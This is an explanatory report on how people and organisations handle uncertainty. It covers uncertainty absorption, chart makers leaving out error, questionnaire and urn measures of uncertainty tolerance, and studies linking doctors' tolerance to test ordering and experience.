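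One way to recognise symbolic analysis is to ask, before it begins, which results would change the plan. If none would, the analysis has no value as information for that decision, though it may still have a social use. It can do harm if outsiders take a thick report as evidence that someone has dealt with the uncertainty. An analysis that confirms the plan is not symbolic if a different result would have changed the plan.

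### Can suppression be useful?

The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued in *The Irrational Organization* (1985) that a good way of choosing may make the choice harder to carry out. People who examine many options and all their drawbacks may end up doubting the one they choose. But a large project needs many people to commit to it and to expect others to do the same. Brunsson therefore thought that considering only a few options, and mainly their advantages, could help an organisation act.

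Suppressing uncertainty is not always better than being paralysed by it. Suppose the highways manager will leave the road unsalted if they cannot decide. At a 60 per cent chance of a freeze, indecision costs 3,600 on average. A manager who treats the freeze as certain salts the road for 1,000, so suppression saves 2,600. At a 30 per cent chance, suppression saves nothing, because a manager who treats it as certain that the road will not freeze also leaves it unsalted.

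Brunsson's defence therefore works only if the false certainty leads people to a better action than they would otherwise take, and if there is no better way to get them to act. The second condition is hard to meet, because a rule such as "salt whenever the chance is above 1/6" also ends the hesitation, without anyone having to believe something false. The argument is more convincing once a decision is hard to reverse and its success depends on effort. People can weigh the risks before they commit and stop dwelling on them afterwards, as long as someone still watches for signs of failure.

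The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues instead that ignoring information can improve accuracy. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), he and Henry Brighton describe how managers at a clothing retailer classed customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for nine months. This rule classified 83 per cent of customers correctly, compared with 75 per cent for a statistical model that used more of their purchase history. A complicated model can predict less accurately because it fits chance patterns in past data that will not recur.

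The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose the true chance that the road freezes on a certain kind of night is 30 per cent, and the regional average is 25 per cent. If the manager has records of only ten such nights, an estimate based on them will typically be wrong by about 14 percentage points. The regional average is wrong by only 5, so the manager does better to use it and ignore the road's records. With records of 100 nights, the typical error falls to 4.6 points, and the local estimate becomes more accurate. The two methods are equally accurate at about 84 nights.

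Simple rules like this tend to do well when they suit the problem and data are scarce or conditions keep changing. Gigerenzer's argument does not support ignoring uncertainty. The retailer could use the nine-month rule and still allow for the fact that it misclassifies about one customer in six, for example by sending a cheap reminder before closing an account. Similarly, a manager who relies on the regional average still has only a probability and should compare it with the action threshold.

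### When the uncertainty disappears before it reaches the decision-maker

Sometimes the decision-maker never gets the chance to take the uncertainty into account, because someone else has drawn a conclusion from the evidence and passed on only the conclusion. James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). For example, a forecaster may see a 30 per cent chance of a freeze and tell the duty officer that the night will probably stay mild. The duty officer then tells the depot that no freeze is expected, and the depot sends the drivers home.

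Organisations could hardly function if everyone had to go back to the original data. But the person who absorbs the uncertainty also makes part of the decision. A forecaster who reports "freeze" only when the chance is above 50 per cent sets that threshold for everyone who relies on the report. This is too high for the highways manager, whose threshold is 1/6. A builder who could pay 700 to protect fresh concrete from damage costing 1,000 has a threshold of 70 per cent, so the forecaster's is too low. If the chance of a freeze were 60 per cent, the builder would rely on the report and pay 700 to prevent an expected loss of 600. Reporting the probability would allow both to choose correctly.

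In uncertainty absorption, someone along the way may know how uncertain the conclusion is, but the economist Charles Manski is concerned with analysts who never establish this. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) criticises exact predictions that depend on weakly supported assumptions. One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate, given without a range, that proposed health care legislation would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions more definite but less credible.

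People who make charts also leave uncertainty out, even when they think it matters. Hullman (2019), in *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, examined 612 charts and other data graphics that leading news and research organisations had published online in one month. Of these, 449 presented data from which readers were meant to draw wider conclusions, and only 14 of the 449 (about 3 per cent) showed uncertainty.

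Hullman also surveyed 90 people who regularly make such graphics for others, and interviewed 13 influential designers and journalists. About three-quarters of those surveyed had shown uncertainty at least once in the past year, but more than a third did so in at most a tenth of their work. Nearly half had planned or tried to include it in a graphic and then left it out. Respondents could give more than one reason for doing so:

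| Reason for leaving uncertainty out | Share of 85 respondents |
|---|---|
| Not wanting to confuse or overwhelm viewers | 62% |
| Not having the information | 47% |
| Not knowing how to calculate it | 26% |
| Not wanting the data to seem questionable | 17% |

The second and third reasons are practical problems that better tools or data could help with. The first and last are predictions about how readers will react, and authors rarely seem to have tested them. Hullman notes that the people she interviewed stated these predictions confidently, as truths that needed no examples.

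Several interviewees also relied on someone earlier in the process to deal with the uncertainty. One journalist thought journalists should make sure that published information was "not so iffy" that readers needed to see the uncertainty. Another interviewee said that scientists generally assert things only when they are really confident. This is uncertainty absorption, since each person trusts that someone else has already checked, and readers see a line on a chart without its uncertainty.

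People can have the strongest reasons to leave uncertainty out when the uncertainty matters most. One respondent had omitted it because the data were unreliable and the uncertainty "seemed too big". A journalist said, sarcastically, that "we only show it when we want to conclude the opposite". Habit can also keep uncertainty out. One respondent explained that politicians would not accept graphics showing it, because other analysts never included it and the more careful work would look less valid. An analyst who starts being open about uncertainty may then lose out, even if everyone would benefit from changing the norm.

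Hullman argues that readers still make assumptions about uncertainty when a chart leaves it out. A reader who sees that two political parties' average scores have moved apart over ten years has to judge whether the change is larger than chance would produce. If the chart gives no indication of spread, each reader has to imagine it, and their conclusions may differ more than if the chart had shown it. The argument is theoretical, and Hullman did not measure what readers concluded or decided. The survey respondents, recruited through Twitter, were probably also more interested in uncertainty than most people who make charts.

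The practice extends beyond the media to electricity grids. According to Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth, grid operators still schedule power stations a day ahead from single-value forecasts of demand and renewable output, with little or no allowance for errors. They then correct the schedule in real time, which works only if enough flexible capacity, such as batteries, is available.

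## How is tolerance of uncertainty measured, and what does it predict?

People often react differently to the same uncertainty. If there is a 30 per cent chance of ice, one highways manager might calmly compare the options, while another might ring the forecaster every hour and sleep badly. Psychologists call this difference uncertainty tolerance and have written many questionnaires to measure it. The questionnaires identify fairly well who finds uncertainty unpleasant, but they have mostly failed to predict what people do about it.

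### Feeling uneasy and acting well

In *Tolerance of uncertainty*, Hillen, Gutheil and colleagues (2017) analysed 18 measures of tolerance of uncertainty or ambiguity. They compared the developers' definitions with those implied by the questions, and found that the definitions varied widely and were often vague or inconsistent. They proposed defining uncertainty tolerance as the set of positive and negative responses people have to being aware that they don't know something.

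In *Uncertainty Tolerance Conceptual Modelling*, Lazarus and Stephens illustrate a four-part model with a nurse assessing a patient who has come to hospital with crushing chest pain.

1. **Stimulus.** Something about the situation is hard to know, because the future is unpredictable, information is missing or contradictory, or many factors interact. The pain suggests a heart attack, but Zach has no known risk factors, and his mild anxiety makes a panic attack possible.
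2. **Perception.** The nurse realises that they do not know the cause. Without this awareness, the model counts no uncertainty, however little the nurse knows.
3. **Response.** The nurse may see a threat or an opportunity, feel worried or curious, and avoid the problem or look into it.
4. **Moderators.** Other factors affect what the nurse perceives and how they respond. A nurse who has just heard about a missed torn aorta may find Zach's case more alarming than an equally experienced colleague would.

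Like Lipshitz and Strauss, Hillen and colleagues treat uncertainty as subjective, but they also count doubts that delay nobody.

A person's thoughts, feelings and behaviour under uncertainty need not match. The nurse feels worried but tells Zach what is and isn't known, arranges a relevant test and goes on caring for him. Lazarus and Stephens report that medical students usually feel some stress when they are uncertain, and that many of them still think and act well. Such a student would score lower for tolerance on a questionnaire about worry than a colleague who calmly sent Zach home without a test.

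The 2017 model arranges responses to uncertainty from negative to positive, with gathering information on the positive side. Lazarus and Stephens object that whether a response helps depends on the situation. Ordering every available test to feel less uncertain may not help Zach, just as another forecast doesn't help a manager who would salt the road anyway. Their version leaves out the positive and negative labels. It also adds a feedback loop, because how one uncertain case turns out affects how people respond to the next.

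Paul Han, one of the model's developers, has since criticised the prevailing view of tolerance. In *Uncertainty tolerance in healthcare*, Han and Hofmann (2025) argue that this view treats uncertainty only as unpleasant and tolerance only as putting up with it. Tolerance in this sense is a poor ideal for doctors, who sometimes ought to be troubled by what they do not know.

### What the questionnaires ask

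The personality psychologist Stanley Budner published an early scale in 1962, with 16 statements about novel, complex or apparently insoluble problems. Medical researchers have often used a four-statement version by Gail Geller and colleagues. Wegwarth, Pfoch and colleagues (2025) tested it alongside two other measures in *Tolerance for uncertainty and medical students' specialty choices*.

The Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale comes from research on anxiety. Its two parts cover distress about an unpredictable future and inability to act (Cobos, Quintero and colleagues, 2024, *Intolerance of uncertainty does not significantly predict decisions about delayed, probabilistic rewards*). The Need for Closure Scale measures the desire for firm answers. Tanaka, Fujino and colleagues used its questions on discomfort with ambiguity (2015, *Are ambiguity aversion and ambiguity intolerance identical?*).

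Two other scales are specific to medicine. Martha Gerrity and colleagues wrote the Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty scale, which Zybarth, Inhestern and Bergelt (2025) re-examined in *Psychometric re-evaluation of the German version of the Physicians' Reaction to Uncertainty*. The TAMSAD scale, for medical students and doctors, appears in *Greater tolerance of uncertainty facilitates thriving in doctors entering postgraduate training*.

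| Measure | What people respond to | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Geller's version of Budner's scale | Four statements, one of which compares surgeons with psychiatrists | 1 to 6 for each statement |
| Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale | 27 statements, such as "Uncertainty makes me uneasy, anxious, or stressed" | 27 to 135; higher means less tolerant |
| Need for Closure Scale, discomfort with ambiguity | Nine of its 42 statements, such as "I'd rather know bad news than stay in a state of uncertainty" | 9 to 54; higher means more discomfort |
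| Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty | 15 statements about anxiety, fear of bad outcomes, and reluctance to tell patients about uncertainty or colleagues about mistakes | 1 to 6 for each, added up within each of the four topics; higher means more difficulty |
| TAMSAD | 29 statements about medical work | 0 to 100; higher means more tolerant |
| Choices between urns | Bets with known and unknown odds | Estimated from the choices |

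Scores on these measures are not interchangeable. A doctor who hides doubts from patients but does not worry about those doubts would score badly on one part of Gerrity's scale and well on another. The Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale does not measure whether doctors hide their doubts.

Scores on the Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale also overlap heavily with general anxiety. Cobos and colleagues found a correlation of .76 between the two among 313 students, which means they share about 58 per cent of their variation (.76 squared). (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) A study that finds unusual behaviour in people who are intolerant of uncertainty therefore has to check that anxiety does not explain the result.

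### What Ellsberg's urns show

Economists infer people's attitudes to uncertainty from their choices, such as the choice between Ellsberg's two urns. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other holds an unknown mix of the two. Suppose a woman can win $10 by drawing a red ball and prefers to draw from the known urn. If she is acting on a probability *r* of drawing red from the unknown urn, then *r* must be below 1/2.

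Now suppose black wins instead, and she still prefers the known urn. The probability of drawing black from the unknown urn, 1 − *r*, must then also be below 1/2, so *r* must be above 1/2. No value of *r* fits both choices. She is avoiding the unknown odds themselves, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

She might suspect that someone has filled the unknown urn with losing balls. But if she can pick the winning colour, she can protect herself by tossing a coin. If *n* of the 100 balls in the unknown urn are red, her chance of winning is

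½ × *n*/100 + ½ × (100 − *n*)/100 = ½

whatever *n* is. Understanding the problem does not fully cure the aversion. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* reports what its title says.

Tanaka and colleagues measured the strength of the aversion with bowls of 24 red and blue chips. One bowl always held 12 of each colour and paid 2,000 yen for a winning chip. The other bowl paid varying prizes, and in half the trials a black panel hid some of its chips. The researchers modelled the value of a bet as

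value = (*p* − *β* × *A*/2) × *V*^*α*

Here *p* is the chance of winning, taken as 1/2 for a partly hidden bowl, *A* is the proportion of chips hidden, and *V* is the prize. *α* reflects the person's attitude to risk, and *β* their attitude to ambiguity. Someone with a *β* of 0 ignores the panel, while someone with a *β* of 1 acts as if every hidden chip were a losing one, as the maxmin rule requires.

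The average *β* among the 26 participants was 0.61. With half the chips hidden, this gives 0.5 − 0.61 × 0.25 = 0.35, so a typical participant treated an even chance as if it were about 35 per cent. With the average *α* of 0.45, that participant would have wanted a prize of about 4,500 yen to choose the partly hidden bowl over the known one, which offered 2,000 yen.

According to the studies reviewed in *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019), people tend to avoid ambiguity when a gain is likely but seek it when a gain is unlikely, perhaps hoping that the unknown odds are better than they look. The pattern reverses for losses. Whether a person appears averse to ambiguity can therefore depend on which bets the experimenter offers. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Ambiguity Seeking Are Not Opposite Ends*, Samo, Huang and colleagues (2018) question whether aversion and seeking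 belong on a single scale, and note that researchers had proposed urn tasks as a measure of tolerance without testing them thoroughly.

### Do questionnaires and choices agree?

Tanaka and colleagues found no sign that people who reported more discomfort with ambiguity avoided it more in their choices. This could mean that questionnaires and urn tasks measure different things, but 26 people are too few to settle the question. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation, calculated from the published figures, runs from about −.49 to .27.

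Participants in *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* also chose between lotteries. Those who scored as more intolerant of uncertainty chose the ambiguous lottery slightly more often, the opposite of what one would expect. But their scores were unrelated to the researchers' model-based estimates of their attitudes to ambiguity, so the first result may be due to chance.

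In *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty*, Paul, Pedersen and Fuławka (2025) used a more realistic task, asking 100 adults to make 120 choices between imaginary painkillers with different success rates and side effects. For half the choices, participants read the probabilities. For the other half, they clicked on each painkiller as often as they liked, and each click showed whether it had worked and whether it had caused a side effect on one occasion.

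The researchers tested three explanations of intolerance. Intolerant people might give bad outcomes too much weight, exaggerate small probabilities, or dislike missing information. Participants as a group did give side effects extra weight and overreact to small probabilities, but their questionnaire scores were not related to either tendency or to how much information they gathered. The data were about seven or eight times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one.

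| Study | People | Choice compared with questionnaire score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and colleagues | 26 | Ambiguity aversion | −.13 |
| *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* | 50 | Choosing the ambiguous lottery, with no threat of shock | .29 |
| Paul and colleagues | 100 | Weight given to side effects | .01 to .02 |
| Paul and colleagues | 100 | Number of samples taken | .02 |
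| Cobos and colleagues | 313 | Waiting for a better reward | .01 |

Tanaka and colleagues used discomfort with ambiguity from the Need for Closure Scale, and the others used versions of the Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale.

A study of a large group of university students found a similar gap between economic choices and personality scales. The students' choices in tasks with real payoffs seemed to reflect different characteristics from those the scales measured. Their answers to direct questions about whether they avoided ambiguity were more closely related to the scales than their choices were.

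Measurement error weakens correlations, but it probably does not explain all of this. Suppose the true correlation is .30, the questionnaire has a reliability of .78, and the task has a reliability of only .50. The expected correlation is then

.30 × √(.78 × .50) = .19

With 313 people, the result of Cobos and colleagues is hard to reconcile with any correlation above about .12.

Paul and colleagues suggest other reasons. Questionnaires measure what people are usually like, while tasks measure what they do at one moment. The painkillers were also imaginary, and few participants had high intolerance scores, so the relationship may be stronger among patients with anxiety disorders or when the consequences are real.

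### Surgeons, psychiatrists and a leading question

Budner reported in 1962 that medical students who chose psychiatry or internal medicine tolerated ambiguity better than future surgeons. The idea became popular, and some people have proposed using tolerance of uncertainty to select medical students. According to Wegwarth and colleagues, some of the best-known supporting evidence is weak. One study ranked psychiatry highest based on six students. In another, the ranking was the reverse of Budner's until the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and gender.

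Geller's version of the scale had a further problem. One item described surgery and radiology as clear-cut and psychiatry as uncertain, and students rated how strongly they would prefer the clear-cut work. A future surgeon is likely to agree, which raises their intolerance score. The link between intolerance and choice of specialty, which researchers were using the scale to test, was therefore already built into the item.

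Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 563 final-year students from 34 German medical schools, using Geller's scale, 13 items from Gerrity's, and a method by Arabella Simpkin and colleagues in which students rate how much a doctor's more or less certain diagnosis would worry them. A year later, 263 of the students reported which specialty they had chosen, and about two-thirds of them had kept to their plans. The table shows the share of variation in scores that specialty accounted for.

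| Measure | Intended specialty | Actual specialty |
|---|---|---|
| Geller's scale | 8.1% | 10.5% |
| The item on surgeons and psychiatrists alone | 26.6% | 26.3% |
| Geller's scale without that item | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gerrity's scale | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Simpkin's scenarios | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Once the researchers removed the leading item, specialty explained almost none of the variation. Small differences between particular specialties may still exist, especially since only 34 students intended to become psychiatrists and fewer than half of the original group took part in the follow-up. But the study was easily large enough to detect the effect reported in two prominent earlier studies, where specialty explained about a fifth of the variation.

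A good scale should find no difference if future surgeons and psychiatrists tolerate uncertainty equally well, so the absence of a link does not show that the scales are bad. The correlations between the scales are more worrying. Without the leading item, Geller's scale correlated at .31 with Gerrity's and at .27 with the scenarios. Gerrity's scale and the scenarios agreed better, at .56, perhaps because both are largely about worry.

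Part of the disagreement comes from the poor reliability of Geller's short scale. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together. Using the published figures for internal consistency, which measure how well the items in a scale agree with each other, this gives

.31 / √(.61 × .89) = .42

Even with perfectly reliable versions, then, many students whom one scale classed as tolerant would look intolerant on the other.

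### Better statistics or better questions?

In *New horizons*, a commentary on the specialty study, Lazarus, Farlie and Karim (2025) argue that researchers need to build their scales differently. Most existing scales rely on classical test theory, in which a person's score is a fixed true value plus random error. Researchers using it usually add up the answers as if every item were equally informative. Lazarus and colleagues point out that the reliability of these scales varies widely between groups, so researchers have to recheck each scale in every new setting.

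They recommend latent-trait models, which estimate how each item behaves. In a common version for items with two possible answers, the probability that someone agrees is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the person's level of the trait, *b* is the level at which half of people agree, and *a* is how sharply the item separates people on either side of that level. Take two people, one unit above *b* and one unit below it. If *a* is 2, they agree 88 and 12 per cent of the time. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent, so the item says much less about which person is which. Researchers can then keep the informative items and find out where on the scale each one works best.

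Lazarus and colleagues also say that existing scales contain too many questions about feelings. No statistical model can fix that by itself. If all the items are about anxiety, a better model will only estimate anxiety better, and a student who feels anxious but acts well will still look intolerant. The case for new questions is therefore stronger than the case for new statistics, although Lazarus and colleagues want researchers to adopt both from the start of a scale's design.

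Zybarth and colleagues recently tested the German version of Gerrity's scale on 136 doctors from 22 specialties, though they had wanted at least 200 participants. The scale's four parts were reliable, but one statement, about how often the uncertainty of patient care troubles a doctor, did not clearly belong either to anxiety or to concern about bad outcomes. Dropping it made the expected structure fit the doctors' answers better, raising one common index of fit from .945 to .962, where .95 counts as good. The researchers also cited lower values on two criteria for comparing models, but these values can be compared only when both models describe the same data, and removing a statement changes the data.

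Anxiety and concern about bad outcomes had a correlation of .69 in the German study, and in the Chinese study they merged into one factor. In *Development and Validation of the Chinese Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty Scale*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) adapted the instrument for doctors who perform endoscopies and tested it on 360 of them. The final version has 16 items, including four new ones about endoscopy. It was reliable, but its structure fitted the data less well than the German version's did. It scored .098 on a fit index for which Zybarth and colleagues wanted a value below .06.

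The new items also show how hard it is to separate tolerance of uncertainty from good judgement. Doctors get a higher score, meaning more difficulty with uncertainty, if they say they stop an invasive procedure when the patient is in pain, and a lower score if they prefer emerging technologies. But stopping may be what the patient needs, and a new technology may be worse than the old one. Neither study tested whether the scores predicted how doctors treated patients.

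### Do intolerant people search more, or decide sooner?

Theories of intolerance of uncertainty allow for three responses to an unpleasant doubt. The intolerant highways manager could keep asking for forecasts, salt the road at once to stop thinking about it, or put off the decision altogether.

The evidence that people who are intolerant of uncertainty search for more information before deciding is mixed. In the beads task, people draw coloured beads from a container until they feel ready to judge which colour is more common. Paul and colleagues report that some studies linked performance in this task to intolerance, but others did not replicate this. In their own experiment, participants took an average of 14.5 samples before choosing a painkiller, and intolerant people took no more or fewer than others.

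*Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites research in which people who were less tolerant of uncertainty were more likely to search compulsively for medical information online, which increased their worry. But much of this evidence is correlational, so worry may also cause the searches.

A well-known experiment by Luhmann and colleagues (2011) seemed to show that intolerance of uncertainty makes people decide too soon. In each of 100 rounds, 50 participants could immediately take a 50 per cent chance of winning 4 cents, or wait between 5 and 20 seconds for a 70 per cent chance of winning 6 cents. The first option was worth 2 cents on average and the second 4.2 cents. Choosing early did not shorten the session, because the time saved was added to the pause before the next round. Participants who were more intolerant of uncertainty were less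 willing to wait. Luhmann and colleagues concluded that some people will accept a smaller and less likely reward to avoid the distress of waiting in uncertainty.

Cobos and colleagues repeated the experiment with 313 students, enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect about a third as large as the original. Students waited in 69 per cent of rounds on average, and their willingness to wait had a correlation of only .01 with intolerance of uncertainty. Those who generally preferred smaller, sooner payments to larger, later ones did wait less often, with a correlation of −.25. Although the best-known evidence for the general idea did not replicate, the researchers still think the idea may be right, because students waiting for exam results often say they would rather hear at once, even if they have failed.

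Intolerance of uncertainty is more consistently linked to difficulty in deciding, though most of the evidence is self-reported. A recent survey of 131 people, two-thirds of them aged 18 to 24, compared intolerance scores with five decision-making styles. People who were less tolerant of uncertainty reported avoiding decisions more and deciding rationally less. This result may partly reflect overlap between the questionnaires, because the Intolerance of Uncertainty Scale includes statements about being unable to act.

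In *Intolerance of uncertainty causally affects indecisiveness*, Appel and Gerlach (2025) tried to change people's intolerance of uncertainty. Each of their 301 participants read about a fictional woman and wrote her advice. She was described to one group as reckless and needing to take uncertainty more seriously, and to another as overcautious and needing to relax. A control group advised her on eating habits. Participants then rated how indecisive they felt about an important decision of their own, and about choosing one of four lotteries, each worth about £1.60 on average.

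| Group | Momentary intolerance (0–100) | Indecisiveness, own decision (11–55) | Indecisiveness, lottery (11–55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised Sarah to worry more | 56.6 | 36.3 | 22.7 |
| Advised Sarah to worry less | 46.7 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| Control | 46.5 | 36.7 | 21.1 |

Participants who had advised more worry felt more indecisive about the lottery than those who had advised less, by 0.54 standard deviations, a moderate effect. For participants' own decisions, the difference was 0.23 standard deviations and could have been due to chance.

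This is the most direct evidence that attitudes to uncertainty affect indecision, but comparisons with the control group complicate it. Participants who advised worrying less were no less intolerant of uncertainty than the control group, yet they were less indecisive overall. Advising more worry raised intolerance but did not reliably raise indecisiveness. If intolerance alone explained the differences in indecisiveness, the two should have changed together. Participants may also have followed their own advice and reported feeling decisive because they had just argued for it. The study measured how hard the decisions felt, not how long they took or how well people chose.

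These studies suggest that intolerance of uncertainty makes decisions feel harder, but they do not show that it generally leads people to search more or to choose faster. It could do either, depending on the person. If half of intolerant people search too much and half stop too soon, the correlation between intolerance and the amount of searching could be close to zero even though none of them searches the right amount. To find out, researchers would need to test whether intolerant people are more often at the extremes, and compare how much they search with what the information was worth.

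### A lasting trait or a passing state?

Early researchers treated tolerance of uncertainty as a fixed part of personality. Lazarus and Stephens argue that it also depends on the situation, particularly the stakes, and changes with experience. Both views have some support.

The students in the specialty study answered the same questions a year apart, during which many of them left medical school and started work. Their two scores correlated at .66 on Gerrity's scale, .61 on Geller's without the leading item, and .46 on Simpkin's scenarios. Some of the change must be measurement error, so dividing each correlation by the scale's internal consistency gives a rough estimate of how stable the underlying attitude was. The results are .74 for Gerrity's scale, 1.0 for Geller's, and .58 for the scenarios. The 1.0 mainly shows that real change can't be separated from measurement error on a short,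 unreliable scale. The other two figures suggest a fairly lasting tendency that can still shift.

The experiment with Sarah shows that feelings about uncertainty can also change within minutes. Participants who advised her to worry more then scored about ten points higher on the 100-point scale than the other groups. Appel and Gerlach measured this immediately afterwards, so the effect may have faded later that day.

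Age may matter too, though its effects seem to depend on the measure. In a study of 300 adults aged 20 to 79, the young adults reported more intolerance of future uncertainty on a questionnaire than the older ones did. But the older adults played more cautiously in a game in which pumping up a virtual balloon earns money until it bursts.

There is less evidence on whether people who tolerate uncertainty in one part of life also tolerate it in others. Simpkin's scenarios covered heart, lung, infectious and psychiatric conditions. Their internal consistency of .79 implies an average correlation of about .48 between students' worry in one scenario and their worry in another. Worry therefore carries over to some extent within medicine, but this doesn't show that it carries over from medicine to money. In choices between bets, the same person may avoid unknown odds when a gain is likely and seek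 them when it is unlikely, and attitudes also vary with the source of the ambiguity. Watching a highways manager make a few decisions about ice would probably reveal more about how they will handle an uncertain forecast than a general questionnaire would.

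## Do experts tolerate uncertainty better, and does it change their decisions?

Much of the research on experts' tolerance of uncertainty concerns doctors, because researchers can compare their questionnaire answers with what they did for patients. Doctors who find uncertainty hard to bear are usually expected to order too many tests. *Why clinicians overtest* (Lam, Pickles and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 65 articles on unnecessary testing, 24 of which named intolerance of uncertainty or risk aversion as a cause. Only fear of being sued, pressure from patients and gaps in knowledge came up more often. In one American survey it cites, 84 per cent of doctors gave reducing uncertainty as a reason for ordering tests of little value.

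That figure shows that doctors test to feel surer, but not that the doctors least tolerant of uncertainty test most. Showing that requires comparing doctors with one another, and studies that do so have had conflicting results.

### Fewer blood tests in Boston

The largest study of doctors' test orders found the opposite of what most people expected. *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty* (Begin, Hidrue and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 217 primary care doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital. The doctors rated their agreement with one statement, "I find the uncertainty involved in patient care disconcerting". The researchers classed 62 doctors as having low tolerance and 96 as having high tolerance, and compared their patients' billing records. The records for all 217 doctors covered 117,644 patients.

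Doctors with low tolerance ordered a standard blood count for 25 per cent of their patients, and doctors with high tolerance for 35 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the odds of a blood count were 0.66 times as high with low-tolerance doctors as with high-tolerance doctors (an odds ratio of 0.66). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the high-tolerance doctors, a 34.7 per cent chance means odds of 0.347/0.653 = 0.53. Multiplying by 0.66 gives odds of 0.35 for the low-tolerance doctors, which is a chance of 26 per cent.

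The table compares doctors with low and high tolerance on all seven kinds of test. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the interval is the range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well.

| Test | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blood count | 0.66 | 0.50 to 0.88 |
| Blood count with a breakdown of white cells | 1.07 | 0.76 to 1.52 |
| Thyroid | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| Basic metabolic profile | 0.78 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
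| Liver function | 0.72 | 0.53 to 0.99 |
| Blood fats | 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.14 |
| High-cost imaging | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.19 |

The imaging result shows no difference, and the interval makes it unlikely that doctors intolerant of uncertainty had more than about 19 per cent higher odds of ordering scans. This is useful to know because scans cost far more than blood tests.

The finding on blood tests is harder to interpret because low-tolerance and high-tolerance doctors had different patients. Among the patients of low-tolerance doctors, 58 per cent were under 50, compared with 46 per cent for high-tolerance doctors, and younger people generally need fewer routine blood tests. Begin and colleagues write in their methods that they adjusted for age, but the notes to their results list age among the adjustments for clinic and emergency visits and not for tests. If they left age out of the test models,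 some of the gap in testing may be due to the patients' ages.

### Thirty-nine emergency doctors

Several earlier studies that linked intolerance of uncertainty to more testing took place in American emergency departments. Budworth, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Is emergency doctors' tolerance of clinical uncertainty on a novel measure*, examined this link in five English departments. They wrote a 34-statement scale of uncertainty tolerance for emergency medicine and matched 39 doctors with 384 of their recent patients. Each patient had come in with one of five problems that often leave the diagnosis unclear, such as headache or chest pain.

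The estimates below show the differences associated with a one-point higher tolerance score on the five-point scale, adjusted for the patient's health, age and sex and the doctor's experience and sex.

| Outcome | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of ordering any test | 26% lower | 60% lower to 36% higher |
| Odds of giving any treatment | 7% lower | 45% lower to 59% higher |
| Total cost, including return visits | 7% lower | About 30% lower to 20% higher |
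| Odds of readmission within 30 days | 18% lower | 72% lower to 135% higher |

All four intervals are compatible with no effect. They make some very large effects unlikely, such as tolerant doctors costing half as much as intolerant ones, but they are also compatible with many effects that would matter to a hospital, including a 20 per cent saving.

The readmission figures are the least informative. About 29 of the patients, or 7.6 per cent, returned and were admitted within 30 days. For patients of a doctor one point more tolerant, the interval for this rate runs from about 2 to 16 per cent, so tolerant doctors could be much safer or much less safe than their colleagues. One point is a big difference on this scale, two and a half standard deviations, so the study is weak evidence about the smaller differences between most colleagues.

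### Experience or tolerance?

Experienced doctors might order fewer tests because they are calmer, or because they know more. Lawton, Robinson and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations in *Are more experienced clinicians better able to tolerate uncertainty and manage risks?*, a study of 90 doctors from three English emergency departments. The doctors' experience of emergency work ranged from a few weeks to 21 years.

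The doctors read about four fictional patients and rated four plans for each. One patient was a 27-year-old man with a fever, a sore throat and a headache. The least cautious plan was to send him back to his family doctor, and the most cautious was to treat him for possible sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and plan to admit him.

More experienced doctors preferred less cautious plans (a correlation of .47) and found uncertainty easier to bear (.50). The researchers then estimated how much of the link between experience and plans ran through tolerance:

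1. Ten more years of experience went with a shift of 0.42 points towards less cautious plans, on a five-point scale.
2. Among doctors with the same tolerance, ten more years went with a shift of 0.31 points.
3. The remaining 0.11 points, about a quarter of the total, is the part that tolerance could explain.

This calculation assumes that experience makes doctors more tolerant of uncertainty and that tolerance changes their decisions. Lawton and colleagues surveyed each doctor only once, so they could not check either step. Doctors who were less tolerant may have left emergency medicine, which would make the experienced doctors who remained look more tolerant. The researchers also chose cases with no single correct plan, so the study does not show that the less cautious plans were better for patients.

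Budworth and colleagues found no notable link between seniority and tolerance. But they recruited only doctors several years into training, whereas more than half of those in the earlier study were juniors. Both results would make sense if tolerance grows mainly in the first few years, although 41 doctors are too few to show this.

In France, 40 primary care doctors treated the same virtual patient, a 69-year-old man who had been growing breathless for several days (Lorenzo, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2026, *Additional Investigations and Referrals by Primary Care Physicians in Uncertain Clinical Situations*). The case was based on an unusual presentation of a blood clot in the lung. The doctors typed questions, watched video replies and then wrote down any tests and referrals they wanted.

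Doctors with less than ten years' experience were more anxious and less tolerant of uncertainty. They also ordered about two more tests and referrals than the others, mostly common blood tests. (The paper gives the averages as 10.2 and 8.1 in one place and 11.5 and 9.2 in another. Only the second pair fits its overall average of 10.3.)

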